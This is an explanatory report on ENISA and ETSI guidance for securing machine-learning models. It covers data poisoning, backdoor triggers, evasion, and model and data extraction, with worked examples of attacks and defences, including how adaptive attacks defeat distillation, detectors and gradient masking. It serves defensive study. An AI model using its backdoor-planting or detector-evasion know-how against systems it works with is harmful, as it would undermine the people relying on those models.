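ENISA also recommends explainable models, even if a team has to simplify the model to get one. An explanation helps investigators work out what went wrong, and the EU's data protection law can require one. But ENISA concedes that making decisions easier to understand can also make them easier to attack. The linear classifier is again an extreme case, since the weights that fully explain its decisions also show an attacker how to change them. A bank that must explain its refusals has to decide how much each applicant may learn, and ENISA gives no rule for that.

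A similar conflict arises over publishing models. Keeping a model's design and training data secret gives attackers less information, but users and developers sometimes want open-source models, which outsiders can inspect and improve.

### ENISA's own reservations

ENISA concludes that "there is no silver bullet for mitigating ML-specific attacks". Attackers who adapt to a defence may get around some of the controls, but ENISA still expects the controls to "raise the bar", meaning that an attack will take more skill or effort.

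ENISA also acknowledged that nobody had validated the machine-learning controls in depth or standardised how to apply them. Researchers tested their defences on different data and against different attacks, so a company could not tell, for example, whether input modification would protect its camera better than adversarial training. ENISA called for standard, enforced benchmarks so that organisations would use the methods that perform best.

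This reservation matters most, because the 37 controls are hard to rank without such results. ENISA advises choosing them through a risk assessment of the particular system, in proportion to the threat. A company can learn from a risk assessment that evasion is its main concern. But to choose between the nine or so controls against evasion, it also needs to know how much each one reduces the risk, which nobody knew in 2021.

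### The 2023 framework

The next step went wider instead of deeper. The Commission asked ENISA to gather existing good practice and to find out what national authorities were doing about AI security. In response, Polemi and Praça (2023), in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, arranged the available advice in three layers:

- The first layer covers ordinary cybersecurity for the computers, networks and people around an AI system, including risk management, certification and the relevant EU laws.
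- The second covers what is particular to AI. It repeats many of the 2021 controls and adds "social" threats such as bias and lack of fairness.
- The third covers individual sectors (energy, health, cars and telecommunications).

A hospital with an X-ray classifier would first secure its servers and staff accounts, then check its training data for poisoning, and finally consult the EU's guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices.

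The framework adds little technical advice to the 2021 report and is mostly a guide to other people's documents. The third layer is the thinnest, and much of its part on telecommunications describes what AI can do for the industry, such as running chatbots. The second layer makes the useful point that a single risk assessment before launch is not enough, because an AI system may continue to learn and its weaknesses may change.

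Polemi and Praça define robustness as the ability to maintain "a previously agreed minimum level of performance under any circumstances". This is broader than resistance to attack, and no engineer could test a system under every circumstance. Requiring a "previously agreed" minimum is more practical, since it implies that somebody has to set a number in advance. When ENISA derived robustness from integrity in 2020, it did not include this requirement.

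For the survey, Polemi and Praça sent 30 questions to national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI, and ten replied. Two countries had guidance on managing security risks over an AI system's life. Three offered platforms on which companies could test their products, but none were designed for AI. Three said that AI incidents should go through the usual reporting channels, and one noted that it had not registered any. No authority required AI companies to use particular security metrics or to keep their risk assessments up to date, and none reported having auditors or certification bodies for AI security. But one country required public bodies and medium and large companies to keep a register of their AI systems and the safety measures taken.

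Polemi and Praça conclude that readiness was low. Ten replies are a small sample for a union of 27 countries, but authorities with strong programmes had good reason to answer, so readiness across the union was probably no better. Several authorities were waiting for direction from the AI Act, which was still a proposal. The framework is inconsistent about what was missing. It states that only guidelines and tools are needed, not new standards or laws, but it also finds that there were no methods for working out the security requirements of certification schemes for AI products.

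### X-rays and electricity

Two companion studies each applied the 2021 approach to one system and added privacy threats drawn from data protection law. The medical imaging edition of ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023) describes an imaginary radiology practice that uses a model to help detect osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The practice's computer sends the patient's X-ray, age, sex and body mass index to the model, which runs in the cloud and returns a probability that the patient has the disease. A radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

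To attempt evasion in this setting, an outsider would first have to get into the scanner or its software, and could then add noise that a person would not notice. Poisoning is easier for an insider. ENISA imagines a malicious radiologist who mislabels the training images out of prejudice, out of fear of being replaced by AI, or for money offered by a competing practice. Access controls would not stop this attack, because labelling images is the radiologist's job, but having a second radiologist label a sample of the same images might.

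The radiologist who makes the final diagnosis is also a safeguard, but ENISA recognises that a busy radiologist may come to trust the model too much. The study lists 29 controls, about a third of which concern the handling of personal data.

The electricity edition of ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023) describes a national supplier with two models. One predicts the next day's wind and solar output, and the other predicts how much power customers will use. The supplier covers the difference with conventional power stations. An attacker could spread malware through smart meters so that they report false readings, which the consumption model would learn from.

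Suppose that a million homes each use 10 kWh a day. To raise the recorded total by 1%, the attacker must add 100,000 kWh, which takes about 1,100 meters that each report 100 kWh. Lowering the total by 1% is harder and takes 10,000 meters reporting zero, because a false reading can hide at most the 10 kWh that a home uses. This difference matters because ENISA considers a power shortage the worst outcome, but its own example of poisoning makes the model overestimate demand, which would waste power.

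The study also contains a conflict between privacy and security. Detailed readings show when people are at home, and ENISA lists burglary, divorce and job loss among the possible results of a leak. The supplier therefore adds up the readings of many homes in a local device called a concentrator and passes on only the totals. But if 1,000 homes share a concentrator, one meter that reports 100 kWh instead of 10 raises their total by less than 1%, which the data scientists who look for poisoned data would hardly notice. The supplier would have to check for strange readings in the concentrator before adding them up.

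ENISA's list for the electricity system has 23 controls. Unlike the medical list, it does not include adding adversarial examples, because evasion is not among the threats. A hacked weather feed could mislead the forecast of wind and solar power without changing the training data. ENISA classes this as the compromise of a component, though it would also fit the usual definition of evasion. Neither list has a separate entry for differential privacy or federated learning, two of the more ambitious controls from 2021.

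### Is most AI security ordinary cybersecurity?

Polemi and Praça recommend treating AI security as "an additional effort to existing practices" rather than as a separate discipline. There are good reasons to do so. More than half of the 2021 controls come with instructions from ordinary security standards, and in both sector studies an outsider usually has to break into a device or an account before attacking the model.

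Reports from industry support the same conclusion. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study by Grosse and colleagues of 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks they reported were on computer infrastructure. Only about three people (2.1%) reported evasion, and two (1.4%) reported poisoning. These figures probably understate the problem, since a backdoor is designed to go unnoticed and a successful evasion can look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Even so, a company that had to choose in 2022 would have been right to fix basic security, such as passwords, before defending its models against these attacks.

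The argument is much weaker for systems that take inputs from strangers. Anyone can send an email to a spam filter or put a sticker on a road sign without a password. The chains traced above show the same difference. Only five of the 13 controls that ENISA lists against poisoning are in its machine-learning class, compared with nine of the 11 against evasion, because much of the defence against poisoning is keeping intruders away from the data. Ordinary cybersecurity helps least against evasion, where a company must rely on controls that nobody had validated in depth.

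The balance depends on who can reach the model without breaking in. For the X-ray system, only a handful of employees can, so good ordinary security removes most of the risk. But anyone who walks past the surveillance camera can reach its model.

### Later work

ENISA does not seem to have revised the 2021 controls or the 2023 framework. It has partly turned to certification. In *ENISA AI and Cybersecurity*, Pascu (2025) announced a paper on certification strategies for AI and listed systems that retrain or continue to learn among the challenges. A certificate describes a product as it was when evaluated, and a model may behave differently after retraining.

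CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* describes an ENISA publication on attackers who use AI. In it, ENISA warned that the most advanced models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, and expected openly available models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. This matters for the first layer of the 2023 framework, because the servers and software around a model need faster repairs if attackers find flaws faster. The 2021 list remains ENISA's most detailed source of advice on protecting the model itself.

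## What did ETSI's reports say about each attack and its defences?

An engineer who follows ENISA's advice to clean the training data still has to choose a method. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), published nine months before ENISA's list of controls, describes the methods known at the time, with their assumptions and weaknesses. It surveys about 90 research papers and concentrates on neural networks. ETSI's more general *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) describes the attacks.

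### The Problem Statement

ETSI defines securing AI as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems throughout their life. ENISA used the same three properties in its catalogue of the same month. But ENISA also listed earthquakes and missing documentation, while ETSI kept mostly to problems that machine learning creates. For each of eight stages, it recorded which properties are at risk:

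| Stage | Properties at risk |
|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Integrity |
| Curating data | Integrity |
| Designing the model | None specific to machine learning |
| Building the software | None specific to machine learning |
| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Testing | Availability |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability |

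Training is the most critical stage in this scheme, because the system acquires its basic behaviour there.

ETSI distinguishes four types of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering, which includes model extraction. It counts three things as poisoning: tampering with the data, interfering with the learning procedure (for example, by sending false updates in federated learning), and replacing the finished model file. The last is an ordinary break-in, which most researchers would not call poisoning.

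The report ends with six "real world" cases, but they are weak evidence that anybody was attacking models in 2020. Four involve using AI against people or login systems, through deepfakes, imitated handwriting, imitated voices and chatbots that mimic a person. The other two concern ad blockers and malware detectors, which do face attackers, but the details come from research papers, not incidents. The clearest real incident appears in the chapter on bias. In 2016, a chatbot that learned from its conversations began sending offensive messages within hours of its launch, because internet trolls had taught it to. ETSI admits that many attacks in the literature are only of academic interest, because nobody has had a good enough reason to carry them out.

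### Sorting the defences

The Mitigation Strategy Report arranges defences in a grid. The rows separate training attacks from "inference" attacks, which happen when the model is in use. The columns separate defences that change the model, its training or its training data from defences that leave the model alone. In slightly simplified form, the grid of ETSI looks like this:

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it alone |
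|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (training) | Improve data quality; remove suspicious data; block poison during training | Combine several models |
| Backdoor (training) | Improve data quality; remove suspicious data; find triggers in the training data; repair the model | Find or disable triggers in inputs; test the model for a backdoor |
| Evasion (inference) | Preprocess data; harden the model; measure its robustness | Detect adversarial examples; restore inputs; combine several models |
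| Model extraction (inference) | Mark the model to prove ownership | Limit queries; detect theft; blur the outputs; fingerprint the model |
| Data extraction (inference) | Remove private details from the data; train with privacy guarantees | Limit queries; blur the confidence scores |

The columns matter to anyone who buys a model. A hospital that licenses a finished X-ray classifier usually cannot retrain it, so it can use only the defences in the right-hand column, which leave the model unchanged. ETSI writes that when nobody can update a deployed model, only defences that change the model are possible, which must be a mistake. Measuring a model's robustness is also in the wrong column, because it does not change the model, as ETSI itself notes.

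A company that faces several attacks will want to combine defences from different rows of the grid. The grid does not cover how these defences interfere with each other, which researchers were still working out in 2021.

### Poisoning

The report uses "poisoning" only for tampering that makes a model perform worse overall, and it counts backdoors as a separate attack. ETSI treats poisoning as an attack on availability because it can make a system too unreliable to use. For example, if enough bad training examples make a spam filter block half of a company's legitimate mail, the staff will switch it off.

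Poisoning is most dangerous when changing inputs require frequent retraining, as with spam filters and malware scanners, because attackers write some of the new data. A model that rarely changes is easier to protect. Testing it on a large, representative set of clean examples should expose the damage, if testers check each class separately. For example, if a model recognises 100 equally common road signs and poisoning cuts its accuracy on stop signs from 98% to 49%, its overall accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point.

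RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which ENISA also names, is the oldest method in the survey. It retrains the model for every example it tests, so testing 10,000 examples takes about 10,000 trainings, or about a week if each takes a minute. ETSI reports that later methods also give better results.

One of these later methods groups the examples by provenance (where they came from), such as a particular sensor or labelling contractor, and tests a whole group at a time. With 100 examples in each group, 10,000 examples need about 100 trainings, which take less than two hours. The results also improve, probably because the defender can measure the damage from 100 poisoned examples together, while the effect of one is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between trainings. The method requires accurate provenance records and assumes that examples from one source tend to be poisoned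 or clean together. The attacker with the "SHOP" signs, who fools a different car each time, would break this assumption by placing a few poisoned examples in each of many sources.

TRIM takes another approach. It looks for the subset of the data that fits together best, and trains only on that. If the defender believes that *n* of the examples are clean, TRIM looks for the model parameters *θ* and the set *S* of *n* examples that minimise the total squared error:

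Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*, *θ*) − *yᵢ*)², summed over the examples *i* in *S*

TRIM fits the model to all the data, keeps the *n* examples with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats until the set stops changing. For example, a very simple model might predict the same dose of a drug for everyone, using the average of the records. Five honest records give doses of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 mg, and an attacker adds one of 90 mg, which raises the average to 25 mg. The false record is furthest from that average, so TRIM drops it, and the average returns to the correct 12 mg.

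An attacker who knows about TRIM would add 14.5 mg instead. The average is then 12.4, and the record furthest from it is the genuine 10, so TRIM drops that one and the average rises to 12.9. The poisoned record stays in the data but does much less harm than the 90 mg would have done without a defence. TRIM's main limitation is that it works only for linear regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum. ETSI notes that it cannot protect neural networks, the main subject of the report.

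Another method compares new data with a trusted set after transforming both with secret keys, so that an attacker who knows the method still cannot tell which data will look normal. Gradient shaping limits how much any example can change the weights during training. It takes almost no extra time, but ETSI found that it could not stop the strongest attacks known at the time.

### Backdoors

ETSI expects the methods for cleaning poisoned data to stop backdoors as well. This is too optimistic about RONI, which might let the "policeman" image through. The report also describes about a dozen methods made for backdoors, each of which relies on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves.

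Spectral signatures are a way to find poisoned images in the training data. Inside a neural network, each image becomes a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, from which the last layer works out the answer. For all the images with a given label, the defender computes the average list *m* and the direction *v* in which the lists differ most. Each image, with its own list *r*, then gets a score:

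score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again. In the surveillance camera example, the network recognises most "policeman" images by the uniform but the poisoned ones by the pattern on the T-shirt, so the two groups' lists should differ. The method assumes that this is the largest difference among images with that label. If the unpoisoned photos differ more among themselves, for instance because half were taken at night, *v* will separate day from night and the defender may miss the poisoned images.

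Activation clustering uses the same sort of numbers, from the last hidden layer, but sorts the images for each label into groups. It assumes that poisoned images form a group of their own. If 950 "policeman" images form one group and 50 form another, the 50 may be poisoned. A harmless minority, such as officers on horseback, might also form its own group, so a person has to check. ETSI cautions that the statistical differences such methods rely on may be specific to certain datasets. Both methods need the training data, so neither can help a company that received only a finished model from its supplier.

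Fine-pruning repairs the model itself. Backdoors often use neurons that ordinary images hardly activate, so the defender runs clean images through the model, deletes the least active neurons and retrains the rest on clean data. An attacker who expected this could plant the backdoor in neurons that the model needs for its ordinary work. Deletion would miss it there, but the retraining is meant to overwrite it. The defender needs enough clean data, and deleting neurons makes the model somewhat less accurate.

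Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. Making the model label any street scene "policeman" might normally take a patch of 400 pixels. If the model has a backdoor for that label, a patch the size of the trigger is enough, perhaps 30 pixels, and its unusually small size reveals the backdoor. The defender can then retrain the model to ignore the patch. The method assumes that the trigger is smaller than the typical patch for the other labels, so it could miss a trigger that covers the whole front of a T-shirt.

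STRIP, the overlay test that ENISA also recommends, measures the model's uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives class *k* a probability of *pₖ*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

Laying another picture over an ordinary street scene makes the model's prediction less certain. It might give three classes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for an entropy of 1.49 bits. If a trigger shows through the overlay, the model might still give "policeman" 99% and split the rest evenly among nine other classes, for an entropy of 0.11 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over many overlays and raises an alarm if the average is low. It works without the model's weights or training data, but it needs many predictions for each input. With 100 overlays, a camera that analyses ten images a second would have to make 1,000 extra predictions a second.

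STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever surrounds it, and ETSI warns that this is not always true. An attacker could train the backdoor to respond only when the pattern appears with something else, such as a red cap. An overlay that blurs the cap would then change the model's output, so the input would look clean.

A buyer who can only query a model can also test the model as a whole. One method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, trains clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs on selected queries. The classifier can then check a purchased model for a backdoor, though it will probably work best on backdoors similar to those it was trained on.

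### Training against the worst case

Against evasion, ETSI rated adversarial training as one of the most prominent defences. The idea is to train the model on the most damaging version of each image. In mathematical terms this is a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average over all examples (*x*, *y*) of [ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at each pixel *i* ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights and *L* the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change *δ* that increases the loss most without altering any pixel by more than *ε*. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this maximum loss small.

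The linear classifier from the first section illustrates adversarial training. The best attack on it has an exact formula, and with *ε* = 0.03 it shifts the score by 3. Suppose an image in the positive class has a score of +2. A common choice of loss for a score *s* is ln(1 + *e*^−*s*), which gives 0.13. After the attack the score is −1 and the loss is 1.31, about ten times as much. Adversarial training uses the loss after the attack, so this image changes the classifier's weights much more than it would in ordinary training.

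Doubling all the weights does not help, because it doubles the attacker's shift along with the score. The model has to ignore pixels that carry weak evidence. A pixel is worth using only if its average brightness differs between the two classes by more than roughly 2*ε*, or 0.06. An ordinary model can add up thousands of smaller differences and classify more unaltered images correctly, so this kind of robustness tends to reduce accuracy.

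A neural network has no such formula for the best attack. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for it in small steps:

1. Start from a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a little in the harmful direction, for example by 0.01.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds *ε*, and return to step 2.

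The search starts again at each update of the weights. With ten rounds, an update takes about eleven times as much computing as before, so a day of training becomes eleven days. The fast gradient sign method is quicker because it takes a single large step, but a model trained only on its results may still fail against an attacker who takes many smaller steps. ETSI concluded that training with PGD gives "quite good robustness", even against attackers who know about it, but that this protection is too low for some applications.

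The protection also depends on the choice of *ε* and on the assumption that an attacker changes each pixel only a little. A sticker breaks that assumption by changing a few pixels a lot. Requiring too much robustness is also a mistake. If the permitted change is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a model that still classifies the image as a 3 is wrong, and an attacker can exploit that error.

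### A guarantee from random noise

PGD may miss the best attack, so a model that withstands PGD could still fail against a better search. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a certain distance. The defender trains a model on images with random noise added. In use, the system makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. ETSI describes this last step as a second round of training, but in the 2019 paper it cites, by Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues, the step is a vote at the time of prediction.

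Suppose that the noise at each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, that the most common answer has a probability of at least *pA*, and that every other answer has a probability of at most *pB*. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

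The linear classifier again shows where the formula comes from. If it has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, noise with *σ* = 0.5 typically shifts the score by 0.5 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.5. An image with a score of −1 changes class only if the noise raises the score by more than 1, which is two standard deviations. That happens 2.3% of the time, so *pA* is 0.977, *pB* is 0.023 and the formula gives *R* = 1. This matches the true distance, because the shortest change that brings the score to zero moves each pixel by 0.01 and has a length of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. For a neural network, the true distance can be larger than *R* but never smaller.

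A radius of 1.16 is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel can change by at most 0.0116, or about three of the 255 brightness steps. The radius also covers turning one black pixel white, but not two, because that change has a length of 1.41. The attack in the first section moved every pixel by 0.03, which gives a length of 3. Covering it with the same probabilities would require a *σ* of 1.29, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. Hardly any image would remain recognisable with that much noise.

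The vote is also slow, because the system has to estimate *pA* from the noisy copies. To be 99.9% sure that *pA* is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 copies that all get the same answer. That may be acceptable for one X-ray but not for a car that has to read signs many times a second.

Other methods try to prove robustness by analysing the network directly. Some give exact answers but, in 2021, could handle only small networks. Faster methods analyse a simpler approximation of the network, which may raise false alarms. For example, a program that knows only that *x* lies between 0 and 1 may conclude that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. These faster methods may therefore fail to certify a robust network, but any certificate they give is sound.

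Most of the remaining defences against evasion were supported by experiments, not proofs. They include compressing images, combining several models, detecting adversarial examples by their statistics, and hiding the gradients that guide attacks such as PGD. ETSI warned that attackers who adapt to the defence had beaten many of them. It still considered them adequate for some uses, reasoning that an adaptive attack takes more effort and is therefore less likely.

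### Model extraction and data extraction

An attacker can copy a model by reading it from the device's memory or by training a substitute on the model's answers. Encryption and secure hardware help against the first method. ETSI describes ways to counter the second by detecting suspicious queries. One of these, PRADA, checks whether a customer's queries are distributed like those of honest customers. In tests it caught all earlier extraction attacks without false alarms, but an attacker can evade it by imitating the distribution of honest customers' queries.

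A method called boundary differential privacy randomises the model's answers near the line between two classes. This interferes with the previous section's attack on the linear classifier, which starts from the point where the answer changes, because it limits how precisely an attacker can locate the line, however many queries they make. But honest customers near the line get randomised answers too, so a bank that used the method would decide some borderline loans partly by chance.

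Owners can also watermark a model so that they can try to prove a theft afterwards. They plant a backdoor, for example by training the model to give a preset label to any picture that contains a certain text. If a competitor's model gives such pictures the same label, it is probably a copy. Watermarking does not prevent copying, and if the thief keeps the model private, the owner may never find out. A method that removes backdoors, such as fine-pruning, might well remove the watermark too.

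Data extraction covers membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from an answer to an input that produces it, for instance from an employee's name to a face. The strongest defences use differential privacy. One of them, DP-SGD, adds noise to each weight update, but ETSI notes that it seriously reduces the accuracy of large models on complex data such as images.

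Another, PATE, divides the records among "teacher" models, which then vote on the labels for a "student" model's training examples. If 100 hospitals each train a teacher on their own patients, any one patient can change at most one vote in 100, and random noise in the count hides the difference. Only the student is deployed. PATE also loses some accuracy. A less demanding option, MemGuard, adds noise to the model's confidence scores, turning them into adversarial examples against the attacker's own classifier.

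### Securing data at the source

Most of the defences against poisoning look for bad data after it has arrived. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (August 2021) is about stopping it earlier, while the data passes between sensors, contractors, cloud services and developers. The report leaves out data theft, which it treats as an ordinary security problem.

ETSI (2021) found no published case in which an attack on a data supply chain had done substantial harm, but argued that a competent attack would be hard to notice. In one related example it gave, somebody sent a malware-scanning website many near-identical files, apparently to teach it to classify them as ransomware, although most of the files could not run. In another, researchers experimentally added malicious records to a dataset for setting doses of a blood thinner, and a fairly small number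 of these records caused a large change in the dose for more than half of the patients.

The main technical proposal is to sign the data. The supplier runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature, computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the signed ones. For a million images, the supplier can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one is left to sign. Checking a single image then takes about 20 steps.

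To protect the whole chain, ETSI would have developers sign much more than the images:

- the raw data
- the exact preprocessing steps
- the model's design, training settings and random seeds
- the weights before and after training
- the test results

Without the seeds, from which the computer generates its random choices, nobody can repeat the training and get the same weights. The seeds can also fix the order in which the model sees the examples. Researchers had recently found that changing this order alone can damage a model, and fingerprints of the individual images would not reveal such an attack.

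Checking every step means repeating the entire training, which can be very expensive. A developer may check only some steps, but if an attacker tampers with one of 1,000 steps and the developer repeats ten at random, the developer will miss the tampering 99% of the time. ETSI therefore suggests a complete check for high-risk uses.

A signature proves only that nobody has changed the data since the supplier signed it. If ENISA's malicious radiologist labels an X-ray wrongly and the hospital signs the file, every later check of the signature will succeed. Signing protects against tampering in transit, but to guard against a dishonest supplier the developer still needs provenance records, second opinions on labels, or the cleaning methods described above.

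Federated learning can weaken poisoning by drawing on more varied data, of which the attacker controls only a part, but it also hides a malicious participant's data. Frequent retraining dilutes any one batch of poisoned data but gives attackers more chances to supply more.

ETSI found no law or standard specifically on the security of AI data supply chains and thought one would be useful. It recommended basing any such law or standard on general principles rather than particular techniques, which change too fast. The principles it proposed were to check fingerprints, retrain on trusted data where possible, follow ordinary cybersecurity practice, keep logs, and treat data and models like any other component from a supplier.

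### Companion reports and revisions

The group also published three background documents. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* sets out a formal vocabulary for attackers' goals, the parts of a system they can reach, and whom the system trusts. Cadzow presents it as common terminology for experts and less informed readers. A 2022 report covers hardware security, most of which the Problem Statement had left out. A February 2024 report covers traceability, meaning ways to establish where a model came from and who owns it.

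ETSI made only modest changes when it reissued the main reports. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) no longer describes practical attacks as uncommon and says that people are seeing more of them, especially impersonation using generative AI or deepfakes. These are again mostly uses of AI against people, not attacks on models. The revision also refers to the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its requirement to test high-risk systems, and it adds a ninth stage, "results", to the lifecycle. The headings for the four types of attack and the six real-world cases are unchanged. ETSI reissued the data supply chain report in January 2025 as TR 104 048.

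ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has the same structure and grid as the 2021 version. It adds an explanation that the defences can prevent, detect or respond to attacks, but it repeats the slip about models that nobody can update. Its 96 references are also the same, and none was published after 2021, so its account of the defences was already three years old when it came out.

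## Did the recommended defences hold against attackers who knew of them?

By 2018, researchers had defeated three of the defences against evasion that ENISA later gave as examples in its December 2021 controls. Their published tests used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. ENISA named defensive distillation as a way to design a more resilient model, gradient masking as a way to make outputs less informative, and a small extra network as a way to spot adversarial examples.

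Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence, because secrets leak and people reuse popular methods. The assumption is especially reasonable here, since anybody can download ENISA's list.

### Why hiding the gradient doesn't help

The gradient shows, for each pixel, how much the model's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attacks such as PGD, the step-by-step search described earlier, follow this gradient. Gradient masking is when a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, so the search finds no adversarial examples even though they still exist.

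The linear classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. Its image has a score of −1, which gives the wrong class a probability of 27%. If the owner multiplies all the weights and the constant by 100, the score becomes −100. Every image keeps its class, because the same scores are still above zero, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Brightening one pixel by one step changes this probability by about 0.4% of its value. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent so small a change in a number this close to zero, so an attacker who watches only the probability sees no change, whichever pixel they try.

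The classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. Changing each pixel by 0.03 now shifts the score by 300 instead of 3, from −100 to +200. The attacker only needs another way to find the right direction, such as using the score instead of the probability, or working on a copy of the model without the problem. A tester who tries only the naive attack will wrongly report near-perfect robustness.

### Defensive distillation

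Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. Engineers train one network on ordinary labels, then train another on the first network's probabilities, for example 90% "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". In both rounds, they divide the scores *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

*pₖ* = *e*^(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

With *T* = 100, the network has to learn scores about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. After training, the engineers set *T* back to 1, and the probabilities become almost exactly 0 or 1. This has much the same effect as multiplying the linear classifier's weights by 100.

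Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5% on one network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that work on the network's scores instead of its probabilities, and these succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation. Raising the distillation temperature did not force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network was confident enough in its wrong answer.

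ENISA's bibliography lists this paper twice, and an annex cites it as a source on the threat of evasion. But when ENISA describes distillation as a control, it cites the original distillation paper and writes that distillation "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks".

### Detecting adversarial examples

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to reject suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in another 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, knew its general design, or knew everything about it. Attackers who knew the detector could defeat all ten methods, and several methods did badly even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

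A detector that is itself a neural network has the same weakness as the model it protects. Suppose that a linear detector watches over the linear classifier. It also has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, it raises an alarm if its score is above zero, and it gives the original image −1. Because its makers trained it on attacks, its weights have the same sign as the classifier's on 7,500 pixels and the opposite sign on 2,500. The usual attack of 0.03 per pixel raises the classifier's score by 3, but it also raises the detector's score by

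(7,500 − 2,500) × 0.01 × 0.03 = 1.5

The detector's score reaches +0.5 and the alarm goes off. An attacker who knows about the detector changes only the 2,500 pixels where the signs differ and 2,500 of those where they agree. The effects on the detector cancel out, so its score stays at −1. The classifier's score still rises by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 1.5, from −1 to +0.5, and the attack succeeds without setting off the alarm.

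The best of the ten methods switched off neurons at random and measured how much the model's answers varied. On the colour photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes nearly five times as large, a real improvement, but it did not stop the attack.

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, including the detector network by Metzen and colleagues that ENISA cites. ENISA also cites Carlini and Wagner's paper, but as a source for resilient model design rather than for detectors.

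Combining weak defences does not necessarily help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, and an adaptive attack still got past them with small changes to the image.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

To test whether these failures were limited to early defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Adaptive attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of these seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The figures cannot be used to rank the defences because the datasets and permitted changes differed.

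Some of the seven defences used operations that have no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few values. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger change can still alter it. The attackers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated how to change each pixel. Other defences changed the input at random each time, for instance by resizing the image, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random versions.

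The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in either. The defence trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy under attack. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% accuracy against input changes half as large. ENISA lists both techniques.

Athalye and colleagues also described signs that a test has met a masked gradient instead of a robust model:

- A single large step fools the model more often than a careful search in many small steps.
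- An attack built on a different model works better than one that uses the model's own gradient.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. Since an attacker with that freedom could replace a cat with a dog, a success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the search missed.

A company that buys a model can ask its supplier for these checks, which require no new theory.

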